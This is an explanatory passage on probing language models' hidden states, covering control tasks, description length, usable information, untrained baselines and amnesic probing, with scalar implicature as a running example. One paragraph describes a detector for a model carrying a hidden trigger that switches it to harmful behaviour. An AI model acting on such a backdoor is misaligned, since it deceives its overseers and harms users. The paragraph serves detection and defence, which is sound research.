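# What probing can show about a language model's knowledge, with scalar implicature as a test case

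## What a probe measures and what a scalar implicature is

Probing is a method for studying what a language model has learned. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, and to do so it computes a long list of numbers for each word of the text. A probe is a small classifier or fixed measurement that reads a property off those numbers without changing the model. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or concern meaning, such as whether an adjective is strong or weak. Probes often succeed, but researchers disagree about whether this shows that the model knows something about language or only that the numbers correlate with the property.

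Scalar implicature is a useful test case for that dispute. It is the inference a listener makes on hearing "some of the students passed" and concluding that not all of them did, or on hearing "the soup is warm" and concluding that it is not hot. The inference requires knowledge of words and a view of what speakers mean by them. Linguists have measured how often people draw it for dozens of word pairs, so researchers can compare a model with people.

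### Hidden states, layers and probes

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector and mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "warm" starts with the same vector in "warm soup" and "a warm welcome" but ends with different ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Much of the early work on probing used BERT, a Google model from 2018. *Open Sesame* (2019), a study of BERT's linguistic knowledge, used a smaller version with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, and a larger one with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. The smaller version produces more than nine thousand unlabeled numbers for each token.

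To look for a property in there, a researcher takes sentences whose words already have the right labels, runs them through the model and stores the hidden states. The probe then learns to predict the label from the vector. Most probes are linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write such a probe as

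ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the hidden state, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a probability. The probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight and adds everything up.

The researcher tests the probe on examples it was not trained on. A linear probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training words, even a meaningless one, so its accuracy on those words is not useful as evidence.

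As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that each hidden state has two numbers instead of 768, and that the property is whether an adjective is the stronger word of its pair. The researcher trains the probe on pairs such as warm/hot and good/excellent, and training produces the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. The probe then gives the following results for four new words.

| Held-out word | Hidden state | Score | Probability of "stronger" | True label | Loss (bits) |
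|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ugly | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 | weaker | 0.68 |
| hideous | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 | stronger | 0.18 |
| intelligent | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | weaker | 1.41 |
| brilliant | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 | stronger | 0.45 |

For "hideous" the score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88. The probe labels a word "stronger" when this probability exceeds 0.5. It misclassifies "intelligent" and gets the other three words right, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

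The loss column gives a finer score. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label, so confident mistakes cost the most. In a balanced set of words there is one bit of uncertainty about each label, and the probe brings that down to 0.68 bits on average. The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this gap to put a floor under the mutual information between property and hidden state, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). Here the floor is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. A better probe might get more out of the same vectors. (Four words are of course far too few for a real estimate.)

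A low score is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, either the hidden states lack the property or the probe is too simple to find it. Comparing layers helps somewhat. *Open Sesame* trains a separate classifier on each layer and one more on the starting vectors, the "zeroth" layer. If the zeroth-layer classifier does as well as the others, the later layers have added nothing that the probe can detect.

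Some papers also use "probing" for behavioural tests, which examine a model's output when it is given a question or a sentence template. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), whose subtitle describes it as probing BERT for the properties of nouns, uses both classifiers on hidden states and templates in which BERT predicts the missing word. Some authors distinguish the two methods as direct and indirect probing. The word "probe" is best kept for measurements on hidden states, because a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

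### From "some" to "not all"

The standard account of scalar implicature comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in lectures in 1967 that listeners assume speakers are cooperative. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation calls for (Grice's maxim of Quantity) and does not say what she believes is false or has no grounds to believe (Quality). The linguist Laurence Horn added scales in 1972. A scale orders words by strength, and a sentence with a stronger word entails the same sentence with a weaker one. For example, "all" is stronger than "some" because "Sue ate all of the cookies" entails "Sue ate some of the cookies", but not the reverse.

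Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, take the case of Alice, who tells Bob that some of the students passed the exam. Bob can reason as follows:

1. Literally, Alice has said that at least some students passed. That would be true even if all of them had.
2. She could have said "all" instead. It would have been more informative, and relevant.
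3. Speakers generally try to be informative, so she would have said "all" if she had been in a position to.
4. Alice knows the results. So she avoided "all" because it is false.
5. Some students passed, therefore, and some did not.

The stronger sentence does all the work here and nobody utters it. Ronai and Xiang (2025), in *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates*, apply the same steps to "the movie is good", where the unspoken alternative is "excellent". (Both of these papers call the phenomenon scalar inference.)

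Steps 2 to 4 rest on assumptions about Alice, and the conclusion does not follow if they are false. If she has marked only half of the exams, Bob should conclude that she does not know about the rest. Alice can also withdraw the inference by saying "Some of the students passed, in fact all of them did." Linguists call this cancellation, and it is the usual evidence that "not all" is not part of the meaning of "some". "The soup is warm, in fact it's hot" is equally acceptable, but "All of the students passed, in fact some failed" is a contradiction.

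An adjective scale can have two poles. Temperature words, for example, form two half-scales, one running from "cool" to "cold" and the other from "warm" to "hot". Strength can be compared only within a half-scale, so "hot" is stronger than "warm" but can't be ranked against "cold".

### How often people draw the inference

For years, most experiments used "some" and "or" and assumed that other scales behaved the same way. Van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *Scalar diversity* on 43 scales, 32 of them adjectival. Participants read a character's remark, such as John saying "She is intelligent", and answered yes or no to a question such as "Would you conclude from this that, according to John, she is not brilliant?" A scale's implicature rate is the share of yes answers.

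The rates ranged from 4% for ugly/hideous to 100% for sometimes/always. A second group of participants saw the same scales in fuller sentences, with noun phrases such as "the student" instead of pronouns.

| Scale | Bare sentences | Fuller sentences |
|---|---|---|
| sometimes/always | 100% | 86% |
| some/all | 96% | 89% |
| warm/hot | 75% | 64% |
| good/excellent | 37% | 32% |
| believe/know | 21% | 61% |
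| intelligent/brilliant | 8% | 7% |
| ugly/hideous | 4% | 18% |

This spread is called scalar diversity. Only 24 people's answers counted in the first experiment, so the 4% for ugly/hideous represents one person, and a ten-point gap between two scales represents two or three. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for the small sample to explain.

The reason the rates differ is less clear. Van Tiel and colleagues tested two explanations, availability and distinctness. Availability, roughly how readily the stronger word comes to mind, had no significant effect. Distinctness, which covers how far apart the two words are in meaning and whether the stronger one marks an endpoint, did. "Always" and "all" are endpoints, but "hideous" is not, because something can always be more hideous. The pattern has exceptions. Warm/hot reached 75% even though "hot" is not an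 endpoint, and dark/black got 4% even though "black" is one.

A single rate per scale also hides variation between sentences. The rate for believe/know tripled when the sentence changed. Aparicio and Ronai (2023), in *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales*, systematically varied the sentences around pairs of adjectives and found that rates varied within those scales too. Even the rate for "some" depends on the sentence. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Judith Degen (2015) with 1,363 sentences from telephone conversations, in which people readily heard "not all" in "I like some country music" but hardly at all in a sentence about helping people "appreciate some of the things that we have here".

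Ronai and Xiang find two faults with the wording of the question. First, it gives participants the stronger word, which they might never have thought of, and this probably raises the rates. In an earlier experiment by Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009) that they cite, 62% inferred "not all" when the question asked about it directly, but only 34% did when they had to judge whether a "some" sentence correctly described a picture in which "all" was true. Second, the question uses negation, and people tend to hear "not excellent" as "rather poor". Someone who hears it that way may answer no while still believing that a good film falls short of excellent. When Ronai and Xiang asked 91 people to place such sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, they placed "not excellent" below "good". The human rates therefore depend on how the question is worded, so a fair comparison asks the model a question of the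 same form.

### Decodable, encoded, used, known

When researchers use a probe to conclude that a model has learned something, such as that "hot" is stronger than "warm", they may be making any of four claims. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some probe predicts it from the hidden states better than a stated baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows why this claim is weak. A hidden state is computed from the sentence, so it cannot contain information that the sentence lacked. If different sentences also get different vectors, no information is lost. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the words do, and a powerful enough probe could in principle decode whatever a good reader could work out from the text. The paper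 concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can find. Barez and colleagues instead recommend the simplest probe that works, since a complex one may be computing the property on its own. The simple probe is the better choice for questions about the model's knowledge because, as Harding explains, a probe can stand in for the model's later layers only if those layers could plausibly read the vector in the same way.

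Hidden states encode a property when they carry information about it beyond what word identity, word frequency or some other correlate explains. In the worked example above, the first number in each vector might have tracked only how rare the word is. Because "hideous" is rarer than "ugly", the probe would then have scored just as well without any information about strength. Researchers guard against this with controls, such as tasks with random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising words. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much the hidden states add to a baseline that the researcher chooses.

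If the rest of the model uses an encoded property, changing that property should change the output in the way the property predicts. Barez and colleagues note that hidden states can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe's accuracy on held-out words can't rule this out, so researchers need to intervene, for example by removing the property and checking what happens to the output.

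Papers easily shift from one of these claims to another. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) describes the intuition behind probing as the step from "the vector predicts the property" to "knowledge about it is encoded", and reports the objection that probes do not reveal whether anything uses the information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) finds a stronger assumption behind some of this work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. An influential argument about BERT depended on this assumption. Researchers saw that probes for surface features, syntax and meaning did best at successively later layers, and inferred that BERT processes language in that order. The probe scores alone show only where each property is easy to read.

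Sometimes decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a model with a hidden trigger that switches it to harmful behaviour. The detector took the average hidden state after "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average after "no", and measured how far other hidden states lay in that direction. It ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. A detector like this only needs to identify triggered inputs reliably, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses that direction.

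The claim that a model knows something asks for more. Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept for representation and turns each into a test on a pattern of hidden states:

- Information: the hidden states bear information about the property. The test is a successful probe.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task. The test is to reduce the information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether performance gets worse.
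- Misrepresentation: the hidden states can get the property wrong. The test is to find an input on which the model errs, shift the hidden state until probes read the true value from it, and see whether the output improves.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the background to the third condition. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one, so it cannot misrepresent. But only a system that can be mistaken has knowledge or beliefs, and its mistakes should explain its failures. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the part of speech inside the model should make BERT accept the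 sentence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties every verdict to a single task. The second objection is more serious for claims about knowledge. Someone who knows that "hot" is stronger than "warm" uses that knowledge when running a bath and when reading a recipe, and notices that "hot but not warm" is a contradiction. A model that used the ordering in only one test format would pass Harding's tests for that format, but few people would say that it knew what the words mean. Harding offers her conditions only as building blocks for a theory, and she applies them to parts of a system rather than the whole.

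A model that fails the behavioural test may still know the answer, according to Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion, when memory or attention can fail. People misread long sentences, for example, even when they know the grammar perfectly well. A researcher can say the same of a model that answers badly while its hidden states carry the right information, and sometimes this is true. But linguists can usually identify what limited the speaker, remove that limit, for instance by providing pencil and paper, and see the competence appear. A probe's success neither identifies nor removes such a limit in a model. The probe is also trained separately, on labels the model never saw, so part of the competence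 may belong to the probe. The claim that the model knows the answer but cannot show it remains a hypothesis until someone finds the obstacle between the hidden states and the answer.

### Knowing the scale and knowing the speaker

Scalar implicature involves two kinds of knowledge that are easily confused. The first is lexical knowledge, such as that "hot" is stronger than "warm". This is true no matter who is speaking, and every pair of words has a right answer that a probe can learn from labels. The second is knowledge about speakers, such as that a person who says "warm" may mean "not hot". This depends on the sentence, the occasion and what the speaker is likely to know, so a pair of words has a rate at which people draw the inference rather than a right answer.

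To draw a scalar implicature, a listener has to know that the unspoken word is stronger than the one the speaker used, but this knowledge is not sufficient. English speakers know that "hideous" is stronger than "ugly", yet only one participant in 24 took "ugly" to mean "not hideous". A language model could order all 43 pairs correctly and still misjudge what speakers mean, by answering yes to every question about it or no to every one. Even strong evidence that a model knows the ordering leaves open whether it interprets speakers as people do, which is why a 2024 study of scalar adjectives tested language models for both.

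## Part-of-speech probes trained on random labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may come from what the probe learned during training rather than from the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking this by training the same probe again on random labels and seeing how well it does. Their control became standard, and much of the later debate about probes is about what it measures.

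The experiment used part-of-speech tagging, which gives every word in a sentence a tag such as singular noun, past-tense verb or adjective. The data was the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged collection of English text with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. The model was ELMo, which came out shortly before BERT and has two contextual layers above its starting vectors (layer 0).

### How the control task works

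A control task keeps the sentences and the set of tags but replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags coming up as often as they do in real text. They then gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. Here is how this might turn out for a few words:

| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
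| Love is blind | love | noun | adverb |
| They love music | love | verb | adverb |
| They love music | music | noun | preposition |

The control tag for "music" is "preposition", which can't be predicted from the word's grammar or meaning. A probe can get it right only by recognising the word from the hidden state and remembering its tag from training. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

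Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and Liang got these results (in percent):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
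| Neural, one hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural probes have hidden layers of 1,000 units between the vector and the tags, so they can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. A probe with one hidden layer scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its low selectivity shows that it could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorising them, though not that it did. The score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

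The restricted probes have far fewer free weights but lose almost no accuracy on the real tags, which suggests that the usual probes were much larger than the task required. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not help. It lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

A simple probe can also miss information. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes on finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word a fixed rule that always attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The neural probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0 on the real task. Some of what ELMo computes about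 sentence structure may be available only to a more complex probe.

The random-label control matters most when the training and test sentences share words, as they mostly do in part-of-speech tagging. If a researcher tests the probe on words it never saw in training, memorised tags don't help and accuracy on the control task falls to chance. A study of adjective strength can rule out such memorisation by keeping some adjectives out of training, but it must still account for correlates of strength such as word frequency.

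### Why the less accurate layer is more selective

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and it was natural to conclude that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with an untrained network that they placed on top of ELMo's trained starting vectors. The linear probe scored as follows:

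| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe's accuracy is 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first for the real tags, but 6.0 points lower for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang explain that probes use word identity as a clue. Many English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its tag. Word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the starting vectors, and this helps on both tasks. On the second layer the probe can't rely on word identity as much but still gets 96.6% of the real tags right, so more of its score has to come from something else that ELMo has computed.

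*Conditional probing* later tested this explanation directly. It trains one probe on the starting vector and the hidden state together, and another on the starting vector with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference in performance between the two probes measures what the hidden state adds. With ordinary probes, the first layer beat the starting vectors by 0.20 bits per tag and the second layer beat them by 0.16. With conditional probes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer's lead over the second fell by half, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits per tag.

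The correction was larger for RoBERTa, a later 12-layer model based on BERT. Ordinary probes suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the upper layers. Conditional probes showed that only the information already present in the starting vectors fades, while the information RoBERTa computes from context lasts much deeper into the network.

### The argument for the best available probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. Its argument starts from the view that probing estimates mutual information. Let T be the tag, S the sentence and R the hidden states that the model computes from S. The formula for mutual information then reads

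I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once the hidden states are known. The argument runs as follows:

1. A probe's average loss equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss is never more than I(T; R). A better probe has a smaller penalty and gives a closer estimate.
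2. Computing something from data can't add information about anything else. For any function f, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). This is the data-processing inequality.
3. The model is such a function, with R = f(S). So I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
4. Suppose that different sentences always get different hidden states. This is a mild assumption, since there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. Then some function g turns the hidden states back into the sentence, and g(R) = S.
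5. The inequality applies to g as well, so I(T; S) = I(T; g(R)) ≤ I(T; R).
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Step 1 is the argument for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. The conclusion in step 6 raises a difficulty for probing as a whole, because a perfect probe would measure how far an English sentence determines the tags of its words, which is a fact about English. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different representations.

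The paper's experiments compared multilingual BERT with word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per tag, which BERT reduced to 0.23 and the plain word vectors to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of the languages. In the other six, its measured gain over the word vectors was slightly negative, which the inequality rules out for the true values. The probes did not extract everything from BERT's vectors. So even the best of 50 trained probes, which the paper used for each estimate, can be some way from the perfect probe of the theory.

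The paper also objects to control tasks more directly. Giving each word one random tag removes ambiguity, since "love" can no longer be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. A lookup table with no learned weights can therefore do the task as well as any other method. The paper adds that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though people have to memorise a lot to learn a language, starting with its words.

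The point about ambiguity is fair, but a control for memorisation has to be a task that can be solved by memorising. The other objection seems misdirected. People do memorise words, and ELMo may too, but Hewitt and Liang are worried about the probe memorising labels that ELMo never saw.

The two sides also interpret the same mistakes differently. The neural probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe, rather than ELMo, had combined two clues, the final "-s" and the signs that the word was part of a name. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that the neural probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so relying on the linear one would mislead researchers more often. That is true if the aim is to tag words correctly, but it doesn't settle whether ELMo or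 the probe combined the clues.

The two camps are mathematically closer than this suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) expresses the errors of both methods in the same form. Each method subtracts a baseline score from the real task's score. Its error is the difference between how badly the probe fits the real task and how badly it fits the baseline, so the error is small when the probe fits both about equally well.

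### Measuring how hard the probe has to work

If hidden states and sentences contain the same information, the useful question is how easily that information can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* acknowledges this and recommends that future work define "ease of extraction", but doesn't attempt a definition. Voita and Titov (2020) had posted one such measure a month earlier in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

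They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the tags, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender has to transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a tag it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But the receiver needs the probe too, so the bits used to send it also count.

One way to count it is the online code. The sender transmits a small first block of tags without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until all the tags have been sent. As a simplified example with invented numbers, take 800 words with two possible tags:

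| Block | Number of tags | Bits per tag, real | Total, real | Bits per tag, random | Total, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | 800 | | 290 | | 490 |

After training on all 800 tags, the probe might be equally accurate on both tasks. The real tags still take far fewer bits to send, because the probe learns a general rule for them from the first few hundred examples, whereas it has to learn the random tags one word at a time.

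The other way, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. Before training, both sides agree on a probability distribution over possible weights. The cost of the probe is how far training moves that distribution, and weights whose exact values hardly matter cost very little. Voita and Titov used this code on Hewitt and Liang's data, with the larger neural probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, random |
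|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Transmitting the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense, since a starting vector identifies the word perfectly but contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that ELMo's starting vectors encode the random tags better, but the code is shorter for the real tags on every layer.

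Code lengths are also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Across ten probe designs on layer 0, the random tags had higher accuracy than the real tags in eight, but a shorter code in none. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed. Training with the variational code also shrinks the probe. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers went from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

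Description length thus gives a researcher most of the intended benefit of selectivity without a search for the right probe. But a short code shows only that the tags follow some simple pattern in the hidden states, and the code will be just as short if word frequency produces that pattern.

### Usable information

A different reply changes the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages. An encrypted message is useless to anyone who can't break the code, but in Shannon's theory it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted message, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

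Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors in advance, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the predictor gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds, but with a smaller family the inequality can fail. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it creates a lot of information that an ordinary reader can use. A language model may do something similar when it turns words into vectors from which a linear probe can extract parts of speech.

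*Conditional probing* takes up this definition and concludes that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. The paper points out that replacing each sentence with a unique number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does. Nobody would say the numbers represent grammar. This is the best short answer to step 6.

Every result now depends on the family of probes. Linear probes get 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech from ELMo's first layer than from its starting vectors. This result is well defined, but a different family would give a different figure, and *Conditional probing* deliberately leaves open which family is correct. Harding's requirement about the model's later layers is one reason to start with linear probes, but it doesn't prove that the model uses its own vectors linearly.

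### What an untrained model scores

In another baseline, the researcher keeps the real tags but resets the model's weights to random values, then trains the same probe on the model's activations. Whatever the probe can still do can't be due to anything the model learned.

Part-of-speech probes do surprisingly well on untrained models. In the comparison of ELMo's layers above, the linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from the untrained network, 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's second layer. The neural probe scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on the second layer. An untrained network's output still contains information about each word and its neighbours, which is nearly enough for tagging.

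Voita and Titov ran the same comparison on seven tasks, again with ELMo's starting vectors left intact. In part-of-speech tagging, the first layer scored 97.8 in the trained network and 95.7 in the random one, with online codes of 192 and 294 kilobits. The trained network had the shorter online code on all seven tasks. It also had the shorter variational code, except at one layer in the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the random network's code was slightly shorter.

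Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, combined both controls and found a problem with the reasoning behind random tags. They worked with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method. The method leaves GPT-2's weights alone, trains a string of vectors to place in front of the text, and reads the tag from the model's own prediction of the next token. The results, in percent:

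| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. It ranks first on the untrained baseline, however, because without a trained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%).

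Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. If that were true, its score on them would not depend on the model, but all three scores are lower when GPT-2 is untrained. The probe has to identify a word before it can memorise the word's tag, and training makes words easier to identify from GPT-2's hidden states. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states.

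Random tags were easier to learn from Hewitt and Liang's untrained network than from trained ELMo, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept the trained starting vectors, while Li and colleagues reset everything. "Untrained" can mean either, so a paper has to specify which parts it reset.

This finding weakens selectivity as a way to rank probing methods, but the control is still useful for its original purpose. If a probe can recover random tags from a set of hidden states, its score on the real tags may also come from memorisation, whether the probe's size or the clarity of the vectors made that possible.

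*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends an untrained baseline for every probe result. Each result should be tested against randomised versions of the same network, because a score can be far above chance and still no better than a random network's. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. In the paper's own tests, comparison with randomised networks removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

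Beating the untrained baseline shows that training made the property easier to read, not that the model uses it.

### Training without the right answers

All of these methods still train the probe on correct labels. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of ability without using correct labels. They train a language model on arithmetic problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, but they assign the rewards at random. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model and the questions.

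Late in the basic training of OLMo-2, an open model, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 4.3 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 79.5. Slightly later, after the developers had switched to more specialised training data, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. The effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and the average change at 12 checkpoints from this later stage ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. Unlike a usual probe, the method also changes the model's weights, so it measures what the model could easily learn to do, which may differ from what can already be read from its hidden states.

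### Adapting the control to a different shortcut

Giving each word a random tag guards against one shortcut, but other tasks have other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state alone.

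Across 25 tasks, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing gives 0.5. But states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs, without detecting anything about the answer.

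Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The origin control assigns a random label to each position in the reasoning, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels at each position among the questions. Early positions keep their higher success rate, but a probe can no longer identify which states at a given position succeeded.

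| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Position alone therefore explains little of the result. The probe beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models. But on one task, a test of causal judgement, Qwen's probe scored only 0.52, which was 0.04 above the control.

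The shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its question. Some questions probably have many more recovering states than others, so a probe that recognised easy questions would beat both controls without distinguishing the useful states within a single chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

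## Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

A trained network can encode information that doesn't help it do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks only on pairs in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb. Tense never varied, so it could not help a network predict the answer. They then used ordinary sentences to probe the networks for tense.

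For one typical network, the probe got the tense right 82.8% of the time. It scored 82.9% when the same network was trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, and guessing would give 50%. The probe was tested on verbs that did not occur in its training data, so memorised labels don't explain the score. Much of the information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which an earlier training task had produced. With random starting vectors, the score fell to about 63%, and again hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

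In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its hidden states. They removed properties from those states and measured how BERT's word predictions changed.

### Deleting one direction at a time

Their tool was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses probes to decide what to delete:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states.
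2. Remove that direction from every hidden state, using h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w. The probe now gives every word the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

The invented adjectives from the first worked example show how this goes. The probe there had the weights (2, −1).

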